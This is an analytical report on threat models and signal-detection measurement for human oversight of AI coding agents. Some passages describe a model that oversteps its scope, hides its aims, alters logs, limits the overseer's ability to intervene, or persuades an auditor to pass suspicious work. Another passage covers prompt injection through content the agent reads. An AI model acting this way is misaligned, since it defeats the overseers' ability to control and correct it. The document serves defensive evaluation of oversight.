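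In specifying the attacker's knowledge, Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a defence should still work when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep small secrets if they are easy to replace and an attacker cannot work them out by probing. A fresh random choice of which approvals a second person will check is a good secret by this standard. A reviewer's checklist is a poor one, since retraining everyone takes weeks and an attacker can infer a lot from refusals.

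Capabilities need limits, because an attacker who can rewrite the approval software has no need to fool anyone. The table gives illustrative entries for a coding agent:

| Source of failure | Goal | Knowledge | Capabilities | Budget | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | To complete the user's task | Incomplete facts about the environment | The agent's normal permissions | An ordinary day's work | None aimed at the overseer |
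| Injected third-party content | To have private data sent out | Public documentation, including the approval screen | Text in files and pages that the agent reads | 50 texts over a month | Revisions after trials on the attacker's own copy |
| Misusing user | To get a result that the rules forbid | Earlier refusals | Choice and wording of requests | One account, 200 requests | New wording after each refusal |
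| Model exceeding its authorised scope | To finish the task by forbidden means, or to pursue an aim of its own | Its instructions, and what it has learned about oversight | Its tools, and the explanations it writes for the overseer | 30 actions per session | Within a session, and beyond it only through memory or retraining |
| Pressure on the overseer | To get one particular action approved | Who is on duty and what they check | Money, threats or authority | Access to one overseer in a team of five | An approach to a second overseer |

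For honest errors, writing "to complete the user's task" as the agent's goal is better than leaving the goal blank, because it rules out disguised commands. Describing which mistakes the agent makes, and how often, is harder. These mistakes won't adapt to the overseer, but they may change with the next version of the model, so the entry should name the version.

With injected content, the attacker only needs to write something that the agent will read. Ditz and colleagues point out that the agent's altered behaviour can go unnoticed, which leaves the overseer with a false idea of how the system works. The threat model should state whether the attacker's words can also reach the overseer, for example through the agent's explanation of a command. If they can, the attacker can try to persuade the overseer as well as the agent, and a test that shows the overseer only commands will not cover this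 attack.

A user who wants to misuse the agent will approve its actions. A threat model that covers misuse therefore needs an overseer other than the user, and it should state how much of the user's activity this person sees. Someone who reviews each request separately cannot notice that ten harmless-looking requests add up to a forbidden one.

A model may exceed its authorised scope to finish the assigned task, or because it is pursuing a different aim and hiding it. These need separate entries, because good results with an agent that oversteps openly don't support a claim about one that conceals its actions. Ditz and colleagues include concealment in their analysis and cite research suggesting that current language models are capable of it, though this doesn't show how often deployed models do it. They add that a model with enough permissions could alter the logs or limit the overseer's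 ability to intervene, so the entry should list exactly what the model can write to.

Pressure on the overseer produces no bad action by itself, so a threat model must combine it with one of the other sources. Ditz and colleagues distinguish coercion from bribery, which changes what the overseer wants. Persuasion is also a form of pressure. In another of Mylius's scenarios, the AI persuades a human auditor to pass suspicious work, helped by being able to communicate with the auditor and by the lack of a second check. Pressure can also be legal, as when superiors give the overseer instructions in the normal course of work. Fatigue and automation bias can lead to the same wrong approval without pressure from anyone, but they are part of the description of the overseer.

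### A worst-case or a realistic adversary

The entries for hostile sources depend heavily on how strong an adversary the team assumes. One reason to assume the strongest is that ordinary testing usually misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An adversary who searches for it can find it much sooner. If a powerful adversary cannot make the system fail, that is strong evidence that unforeseen chance events won't either.

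A defence that withstands a worst-case attacker, who has full knowledge of it, will also withstand attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold. Descriptions of realistic attackers can also go out of date quickly as methods spread and tools improve.

An adversary without limits defeats every safeguard. Almost any person, for example, would give in to a large enough bribe or a frightening enough threat. Schwinn and colleagues consider unconstrained attackers more useful for checking that a test works than as realistic threats. Carlini and colleagues want the threat model for a defence with a security purpose to be based on some real adversary. They note that attacks on self-driving cars' vision are a popular scenario in the literature, though real attackers may have little financial reason to carry them out.

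Defending against improbable attackers also has drawbacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of accuracy on normal inputs may be too much. A developer who inspects every command for sabotage will get less done and will probably refuse more sound commands.

If overseers pass a worst-case test, a team can be fairly confident that they will also stop weaker attackers working within the same limits. If they fail, the team learns that an attack can get past them, but not how often anyone will use it. A pass against a realistic adversary supports an estimate of how well the overseers handle that adversary only, and only while the description of the adversary remains accurate. A failure against a realistic adversary is more urgent than a worst-case failure, because someone could plausibly carry out the same attack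 soon.

Nobody can test the true worst case for human overseers. Researchers who know the inner workings of an image classifier can compute, at least approximately, which small change to a picture does the most damage. No such calculation exists for a person, so "worst case" in an oversight test means the best attack the red team found.

For most oversight claims, the most defensible threat model assumes that the attacker knows how the oversight works but has only the access and budget that real attackers could have. Knowledge of the oversight leaks easily and is hard to make secret again, whereas bribing a whole team is expensive and risky. Claims about honest error should use realistic errors, because an error chosen to be as hard to spot as possible is in effect an attack.

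### Why fixed attacks set no ceiling

Suppose the threat model allows a set A of attacks, and s(a) is the probability that attack a gets a bad action approved. An attacker who is free to choose will look for the attack with the highest s(a) in A. Testers who only try a fixed selection F can at best learn the highest s(a) in F. Because F is part of A,

> highest s(a) in F ≤ highest s(a) in A.

Apart from sampling error, the test therefore gives a lower bound on the attacker's success rate but no upper bound. Schwinn and colleagues make the same point about neural networks, where attacks give only an upper bound on robustness. Mathematical certificates can provide a lower bound for a network, but nobody can write one for a human reviewer.

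An average success rate can hide one highly effective attack. If 19 attacks each succeed 2% of the time and a twentieth succeeds 60% of the time, the average is 4.9%, but an attacker who discovers the twentieth will keep using it. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since overseers may become suspicious and attackers may learn, so the threat model needs entries for both budget and adaptation.

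Schwinn and colleagues reported in 2025 that most improvised defences for neural networks had turned out to be flawed, often when other researchers applied standard attacks that already existed when the defence was published. Automated attacks on language models were then still weaker than human ones, and usually succeeded well under 100% of the time even against undefended models. Other researchers had reached nearly 100% by combining human-designed attacks with automated optimisation. Relying on the automated attacks alone would therefore have greatly overestimated the models' robustness.

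Carlini and colleagues explain that old attacks do badly against new defences because their designers tuned them to defeat earlier ones. They consider resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence a bare minimum that gives no evidence about later attacks. They also see little use in running many nearly identical attacks. A team learns little more about its reviewers from fifty rewordings of the same disguise than from one.

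Researchers sometimes check a test by giving the attacker unlimited power and confirming that the defence fails. Schwinn and colleagues find this check hard with language models, because even unconstrained attacks take a lot of manual work. It is easier with human overseers, because the testers can let the red team control everything a developer sees, including which command appears on the screen. If the developers still refuse all the bad commands, they cannot be relying on the display, and they may be refusing almost everything.

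A red team that adapts to the overseers still gives only a lower bound on how often oversight can fail, but a much more informative one. The result should be reported with the team's size, time and knowledge of the system, for example, "Three testers who knew the checklist got 4 of 60 bad commands approved in two weeks."

### Starting from the decision

No team can describe every system state and adversary, so it needs a way to choose which ones to cover. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) start with the decision the evaluation should inform, then derive the threat model, concrete risk scenarios, the capabilities critical to those scenarios, and finally the threshold at which a capability becomes dangerous. They write as practitioners about the dangerous capabilities of AI models, mostly in cybersecurity, and have not tested their advice experimentally.

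In the running example, a decision-maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The decision covers the next year and one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the threat model doesn't need a scenario about them. The decision-maker is worried only about developers who already work at the infrastructure. These insiders already know the target, so the ability to research it from outside is not critical. The ability to move from one machine to others inside the network remains critical. The example threshold is that the AI can write code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time.

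The same reasoning narrows a threat model for oversight. A company deciding whether to let a coding agent work on production data, with its own developers approving each command, first needs entries for honest error and injected content. If it is deciding whether to sell the agent to the public, users who misuse the agent become a central threat, and user approval can no longer count as the safeguard.

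Gekker and colleagues also want teams to decide which kind of risk they are measuring. One option is residual risk, the risk that remains assuming nobody bypasses the safeguards. This is the wrong measure for an oversight test, because the test has to find out whether a bad action can get past the overseer.

They require a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the threat model, and be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a result crosses it. Disagreements about the threshold should happen in the design phase.

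## Describing how the human overseer can fail

"Developers may get tired" becomes testable if it is restated as a prediction that developers approve destructive commands more often in the last hour of a shift than in the first. To write a prediction like this for each way an overseer can fail, a team has to separate poor judgement from reluctance to intervene. Signal detection theory does this by treating the overseer as a detector.

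### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

The hit rate, H, is the share of bad actions the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound actions the overseer rejects. Neither means much without the other. For example, a developer who rejects every command has a perfect hit rate but blocks all work.

The theory assumes that each action gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is bad. Bad actions give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the overseer rejects any action whose evidence is above some cutoff. If the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for both kinds of action, then

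> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the overseer tells bad actions from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two kinds of action. A higher c means the overseer wants more evidence before rejecting an action.

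Suppose Team A refuses 80% of bad commands and 10% of sound ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is about 2.12 and c is about 0.22. Team B refuses 60% of bad commands and 3.1% of sound ones, which gives about the same d′ but a c of 0.81. If 20 of 1,000 commands are bad, Team A stops 16 of them and holds up 98 sound ones, while Team B stops 12 and holds up about 30.

Team B is just as good at recognising danger, so it probably doesn't need a course on destructive commands. To get more refusals, the company should look at what discourages refusing, such as a deadline or a slow procedure for resubmitting a refused command. Team C refuses 60% of bad commands and 10% of sound ones, which gives it a d′ of only 1.53, so telling it to be stricter would mostly hold up more sound work. It needs better evidence, such as a screen that shows the whole command, or more time and training.

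These formulas are a simplification. The spread of evidence may differ between bad and sound actions, and a single d′ can hide a mix of obvious and subtle failures. The formulas also fail when H or F is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so analysts usually adjust the counts slightly.

### Why a rational overseer rejects less when failures are rare

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the standard formula for the best criterion, which they apply to an operator who must authorise an autonomous weapon's targets. Let p be the prevalence, the share of all reviewed actions that are bad. Let K be the cost of refusing a sound action instead of approving it, and M the cost of approving a bad action instead of refusing it. Then

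> β* = [(1 − p) / p] × (K / M)
>
> c* = ln β* / d′

The quantity β* is how many times more likely the evidence must be to come from a bad action than from a sound one before rejection is worthwhile. It rises as bad actions become rarer, and falls as they become more costly. For an overseer with a d′ of 2.12, the formulas give these results:

| Prevalence of bad actions | Cost of approving a bad action (M / K) | Best c | H | F |
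|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 86% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.09 | 49% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.17 | 13% | 0.06% |

If the agent improves so that 0.1% of its actions are bad instead of 1%, a perfectly rational overseer's hit rate falls from 86% to 49%, even though the overseer is no more tired or less skilled. Any claim that "our reviewers catch 86% of bad actions" is then false. The company is still better off, because the overseer now approves about 51 bad actions out of every 100,000 actions instead of about 143.

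The formula can also be used to infer how much worse one error must be than the other for a team's criterion to be optimal. At a prevalence of 1%, Team A's criterion is optimal if approving a harmful command is about 62 times as bad as refusing a sound one, and Team B's if it is about 18 times as bad. If the company estimates this ratio at 60, Team B is too lenient, probably because the developers bear the delay after a refusal, while someone else bears most of the loss when data disappears.

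### When the evidence does not reach the overseer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task with three preconditions. The relevant cues must be available to the overseer, who must detect them and interpret them correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer be able to act and that a suitable action be feasible in the situation.

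Availability fails when the screen leaves out the cue, such as the name of the connected database. Developers will then refuse deletions in production and in a test copy equally often, so H will be no higher than F for that class of action. A fuller display will improve this, but extra time will not. If developers already refuse production deletions much more often than test deletions on the ordinary screen, they must be getting the information from somewhere.

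Sometimes the cue is on the screen and the overseer doesn't notice it. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research in which radiologists missed more than a third of the cancers they failed to report because they never looked directly at the surrounding area. To test for this kind of failure, researchers can highlight the existing cue without adding any information. If H then rises and F stays about the same, the overseers had been overlooking the cue. If highlighting changes nothing, or eye-tracking shows that they read the decisive words and approved anyway, they misinterpreted the cue.

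### Automation bias, and how to recognise it

An overseer with automation bias approves a bad action because a machine recommended it. A low hit rate on bad actions that a machine recommended isn't enough to show this bias, because good overseers also use the machine's advice. Douer and Meyer point out that a rational overseer should use two cutoffs, a low one for items the machine has flagged and a higher one for items it has passed.

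Suppose 1% of actions are bad, approving a bad action is 100 times as harmful as refusing a sound one, and an automated checker flags 80% of bad actions and 10% of sound ones. If the overseer's own evidence is independent of the checker's, a rational overseer with a d′ of 2.12 refuses 98% of the bad actions that the checker flagged, but only 64% of those it passed. Without the checker, the same overseer would refuse 86% of both groups. With the checker, the overseer misses more of the bad actions that the checker passed but does better overall, because H, the share of all bad actions refused, rises to 91% and F, the share of sound actions refused, falls to 8%.

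A test for automation bias should therefore show overseers the same actions with and without the checker's advice. If H on actions the checker wrongly passed falls well below what rational use of the advice would produce, the overseers are relying too much on the advice. If H on those actions is the same in both conditions, there is no automation bias, though the overseers may be underusing the checker.

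In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used signal detection to see how advice affects people's judgements. They asked 290 people in the United Kingdom whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Each person completed ten training trials and ten test trials. One group worked without AI. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Of these, one received only the recommendations, one also received explanations, and one also received tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence and uncertainty but received no recommendation.

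Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion (c) did. All three groups with recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of the group without AI. The group that only explored the evidence had roughly the same criterion as the group without AI, but took much longer than people who received a bare recommendation (48.5 seconds against 28.9). Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

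Measuring only accuracy would have missed this shift. It is less clear how far the shift applies to oversight, because a hit in this experiment meant finding a theme rather than catching an AI error. If saying "yes" to a theme is like approving an action, the same shift would make overseers approve more bad actions and refuse fewer sound ones. But the experiment used word puzzles with no consequences, so it is weak evidence that this happens at work.

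### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran a much larger experiment with professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used this data to train two kinds of AI to predict who would perform well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither characteristic.

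In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to receive the fair AI's grades and 477 to receive the generic AI's. They warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

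The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They followed neither closely, choosing the first applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI graded that applicant two points higher. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce their nationality bias. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

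Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Aversion describes how often participants departed from the advice, but the generic AI still shifted their choices in its direction. Overseers can reject much of a machine's output and still pass on its bias if their rejections have little to do with it. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of good oversight.

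The experiment does not provide H or F, because the researchers estimated how applicants' characteristics and the AI's grades affected choices but did not label each recommendation as sound or discriminatory. A follow-up could count a recommendation as bad if removing gender and nationality from the calculation would reverse it. H would then be the share of bad recommendations that overseers reject, and F the share of other recommendations that they reject. If the professionals treat the two AIs alike, H should be close to F. An H much higher than F would mean that they can recognise discrimination.

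In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The overseers' intentions are therefore at least as plausible an explanation as a failure to notice the bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, warns that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

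### Approval fatigue

After enough prompts, a user may stop reading them. If a developer with Team A's rates starts approving half of all requests without looking, H falls from 80% to 40% and F from 10% to 5%. The formula then gives a d′ of only 1.39, although the developer still judges the commands they do read as well as before.

A developer who reads every command but uses a strict enough cutoff for refusing could also have a hit rate of 40%. With Team A's original sensitivity, this developer would refuse only about 0.9% of sound commands, not 5%. The false-alarm rate therefore helps distinguish someone who isn't reading from someone who wants a lot of evidence before refusing. Fewer prompts may help the first, while the second needs a reason to refuse more readily.

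Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that do not increase when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether people disagree with the agent less over time. These are useful warnings, but practice can also make a reviewer faster, and a better agent deserves fewer refusals. Decisive evidence of fatigue would be H and F falling together over a session, with prevalence and difficulty constant, and recovering after a break. If both stay level throughout the session, fatigue has not impaired the reviewers, even if they have become faster.

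To measure this, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse for performance reviews. The method is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Reviewers might learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

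Evidence about people who supervise agents is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who trusted a coding agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. Such developers should catch dangers that are visible in the plan but miss dangerous actions that depart from it. A test could check this with equally destructive commands, some visible in the plan and some that depart from it. If H were the same for both, the developers would not be relying on the plan.

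### Missing failures because they are rare

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a higher share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after that period ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session,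 at a prevalence of 50%.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Those rates correspond to a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists required more evidence when cancer was rare. The optimal-criterion formula would give a much larger shift if each type of error were as serious in the laboratory as in the clinic, but a missed cancer was surely more serious in the clinic, where it could harm a real patient. The value of d′ was 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory, which could mean that the radiologists also searched less thoroughly in the clinic,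 but with only 50 cases of each kind the difference may be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, which weakens the comparison. They doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder when the patients seem real. They say they could not run the ideal experiment because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms. Anyone testing whether an overseer catches rare AI failures will have the same difficulty.

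The prevalence of each kind of target matters, as well as the overall prevalence. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the data came from a game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found an item 92% of the time if its kind appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of the time if its kind appeared in less than 0.15%. A reviewer with a good overall hit rate may therefore still miss most of the very rare failures, so H should be reported separately for each type of failure.

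*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) notes that low prevalence usually reduces false alarms as well as hits. People also tend to stop searching sooner. If low prevalence explains an overseer's misses, then H, F and the time spent on each approval should all be lower when bad actions are rare, even in the first few minutes of a shift. If H for the same bad actions is the same at 1% and 20% prevalence, low prevalence isn't the cause. Some misses may be slips of the hand. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always give the same response can give it too quickly. An undo button should let overseers correct most of these slips, but not the misses caused by ending a search too soon.

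The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. They also raised false alarms, which suggests that they changed the searchers' criterion for reporting a target more than their ability to see one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planted errors may therefore be more useful for measuring oversight than for improving it. Rewards may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although prevalence had a stronger influence.

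Most of these experiments used pictures, and reviewing commands is a different task, so the numbers may not carry over. But the direction of the effect should be similar, because the optimal-criterion formula applies to any kind of evidence.

### Acting too late, or to no effect

An overseer can detect a bad action and still fail to prevent the harm. Suppose people monitoring an agent press stop for 90% of destructive operations, but half of those stops come after the operation has finished. They stop only 45% of the operations in time. A team that records only the overseers' decisions can't tell which stops came too late.

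To reveal this failure, testers should record when the cue appeared, when the overseer acted and when the damage became irreversible, and compare H with the share of harm averted. If the two match, the interventions are arriving in time and working. Delay matters less when every command waits for approval, but a refusal may still have no effect if the agent can reach the same result by another route.

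Slow reactions are only one reason an overseer might fail to act. Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and coordination, among other things, and that the obstacles to intervening can include effort and financial cost. In the hiring case they examined, two people were formally responsible for oversight, which created a risk that each would leave it to the other. Neither would then reject a bad recommendation at work, even though both might recognise it when a researcher asked them about it.

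### Loss of skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this also applies to AI agents, and that overseeing an agent can weaken the skills oversight requires. They cite studies of declining critical thinking and vigilance among AI users, and initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Essay writing differs greatly from reviewing an agent's commands, so how fast overseers lose their skills remains an open question.

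Unlike fatigue, loss of skill should appear over months and persist after a rest. Overseers' d′ on a fixed set of actions should fall, and they should perform worse when they do the underlying task themselves. A comparison group that regularly works without AI should decline less. If both measures remain stable for a year, the overseers have not measurably lost skill in that time.

The fixed set matters because the agent can change too. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers then use those approvals to train the next version of the agent. If H falls on the new agent's actions but not on the fixed set, the agent's output has become harder to judge and the overseers have not become worse at judging it.

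### Can design supply the missing abilities?

Ben Green has argued that policies on human oversight rely on abilities people do not have. Sterz and colleagues report that he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which called for human discretion or for limits on fully automated decisions. Critics such as Green see little evidence that people and algorithms reliably make better decisions together than either does alone. People follow bad algorithmic advice and override good advice, and remedies such as training or confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. Oversight may then mainly serve to legitimise a flawed system. Green proposes requiring evidence that people can oversee a particular system before anyone relies on them to do so.

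Sterz and colleagues accept much of this but consider the research mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught automated errors. They also cite a design in which the machine offers a short list of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the list has only one answer, the system uses it, and otherwise a person chooses from the list. Restricting people's choices this way has made the joint decisions more accurate on some tasks.

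Mitchell and colleagues put more faith in design. They want developers to make users record their own view before seeing the agent's, require explicit verification before consequential actions, and group related actions for review. They also want employers to rotate staff, enforce breaks, and stop rewarding people for the volume they approve. They think better explanations alone won't be enough, because users rarely study them closely and explanations can encourage misplaced trust. Gaube and colleagues also say oversight needs suitable interfaces, training and organisation, but concede that real-time oversight of systems with many interacting agents may be infeasible.

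Green largely agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that current oversight is unreliable, but they differ over what should follow. Measuring whether a given design raises H without raising F under ordinary working conditions would do much to settle the disagreement. Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Gaube and colleagues provide such measurements for their proposals. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed unclear responsibilities and hidden dependencies. This shows that the template is useful for planning, but not that overseers working under the resulting plan catch more errors.

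Better working conditions cannot remove every limit on the human's contribution. Douer and Meyer measure this contribution as the share of uncertainty about the final decisions that the machine's classifications do not remove. In their model, this share falls towards zero as the machine's sensitivity grows relative to the human's, even though the human is perfectly rational and always has the final word. They therefore call broad policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading. A small share can still be valuable, since the few decisions that the human changes could be the ones that prevent a disaster. But a company that relies on this needs to show that its overseers change the right decisions.

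For now, Green's demand that evidence come first is the safer basis for a threat model. It requires a team to treat each design improvement as a prediction about H, F or time, but not to assume that overseers will fail. For example, a company that introduces enforced breaks should expect H to recover after each one, and should stop citing the breaks as a safeguard if H doesn't recover.

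## Turning a threat model into a testable question

A company that has described its coding agent, the sources of failure and its overseers still has to decide what to ask about them. Suppose the agent can write a short explanation under each command it proposes, and the company wants to know whether these explanations help its reviewers. "Help" could mean that reviewers like the explanations, approve commands faster, or catch more mistakes. These can conflict, since reviewers who approve faster may well catch fewer mistakes.

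### A template for the question

The threat model already contains most of what a testable version needs, and the team can use it to fill in a template:

> Under [conditions], when [source of failure] leads [system] to propose bad actions, how does [measure] for [overseers] compare with [comparator]? We predict [direction and size] and will reject this prediction if we observe [refuting result].

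The overseers in the test should resemble the people who will do the job. "Our reviewers" could mean the developers who use the agent every day or a security team that sees only suspicious commands. Here the company means its developers. The system slot holds the agent's version and the kind of oversight, in this case approving commands one by one.

When the agent makes an honest error, its explanation isn't meant to deceive, but it probably contains the same mistake as the command. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, the attacker may control the explanation too. A good result with honest errors is therefore poor evidence about attacks, so the company needs a separate question for each, starting with honest errors.

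The conditions should include anything likely to change the answer. For example, developers might read every explanation if they get ten requests a day, and none if they get a hundred. The natural comparison is the same screen without explanations. The study should measure both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F).

The team needs to predict a size as well as a direction, because a large enough trial could detect an increase in H of half a percentage point. "Explanations help" would then be true but of little use. If each explanation takes ten seconds to read, 100 requests cost a developer about 17 minutes a day. The company decides that this is worth paying for 10 more points of H. With illustrative figures, the full question becomes:

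> On a normal working day with up to 100 requests, when the current version of the agent mistakenly proposes commands that would destroy production data, how do H and F differ between developers who see its explanations and developers who see only the commands? We predict that explanations will raise H by at least 10 percentage points and F by no more than 2. We will give up the prediction if H does not rise or if F rises by more than 5 points.

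A 4-point increase in H would be inconclusive, which is a legitimate outcome as long as the team has said so beforehand.

### Choosing the comparator

Whether a claim succeeds can depend on the comparator. Suppose that, in a trial large enough to rule out chance, developers who see an automated checker's advice refuse 85% of destructive commands (the hit rate) and 4% of sound ones (F). The table compares this result with four alternatives, using invented hit rates. F is 4% for every alternative except "no review", where it is zero.

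| Comparator | H | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | Developers with the checker stop destructive commands | Supported |
| Developers alone | 70% | The checker helps developers | Supported |
| Developers with the old checker | 85% | The new checker helps developers more than the old one | Refuted |
| Checker alone | 90% | Developers improve on the checker | Refuted |

The right baseline is whatever the company would otherwise do. If it is considering letting the checker decide by itself, it should compare the developers against the checker alone. If it already has an older checker, a comparison against developers who have no checker is irrelevant to the purchase.

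Any reviewer who refuses even one bad command will beat "no review" on H, so the comparison becomes informative only once false alarms count too. If 100 of 10,000 commands are destructive, the developers in the example stop 85 of them but also hold up 396 sound ones. Ignoring the time they spend, their review is better than no review only if approving a destructive command does at least 4.7 times as much harm as refusing a sound one. That is almost certainly true of deleting customer data, but perhaps not of overwriting a file that has a backup.

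Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a systematic way to make such comparisons, though they study how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to cause harm rather than oversight. They recommend at least three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. People in the first condition should keep their usual tools, such as web search, because taking these away would make the AI seem more helpful than it is. Developers who review without a checker should likewise keep their documentation and logs. The AI-alone condition shows whether people add anything to the AI's work.

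Vaccaro and colleagues then define two ratios:

> Uplift = (people with AI) / (people alone)
>
> Synergy = (people with AI) / (the better of people alone and AI alone)

In the table's example, uplift is 85/70, or 1.21, and synergy is 85/90, or 0.94. The checker helps the developers catch more destructive commands, but the company would catch even more by using the checker alone.

Ratios have drawbacks as a measure of oversight. An increase in H from 2% to 4% gives the same uplift as one from 45% to 90%. If people alone score zero, uplift is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the AI has given someone a new ability, which makes sense for building weapons but is not very informative when a reviewer catches one error instead of none. Ratios of H also ignore false alarms. For most oversight questions, it is safer to report the differences in H and F.

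The same paper lists circumstances that researchers should specify in advance because they can change the result. These include how familiar people are with the model, which tools and workflows surround it, and whether people can learn through repeated use. These belong under "conditions" in the template.

### Sandwiching

Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors, shows why the choice of comparator matters. Researchers can't tell whether supervision worked if nobody can tell whether the AI is right. In 2021, Cotra proposed a solution called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then judge the results.

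Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects, and others from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

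On MMLU, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the chatbot, while the chatbot alone scored 66% at best. On QuALITY the figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. The experiment could have refuted the claims that the chatbot helps people and that people with the chatbot do better than the chatbot alone, but it refuted neither.

The size of the second effect depends on how well the researchers prompted the chatbot when testing it alone. When they simply asked it the MMLU questions, it scored 57%, so people seemed to add 18 points. Giving it five worked examples raised its score to 62%. Having it also reason step by step 20 times and choosing the best attempt raised the score to 66%, which cut the apparent human contribution to about 10 points. Weak prompting in the AI-alone condition will therefore make human oversight look better than it is.

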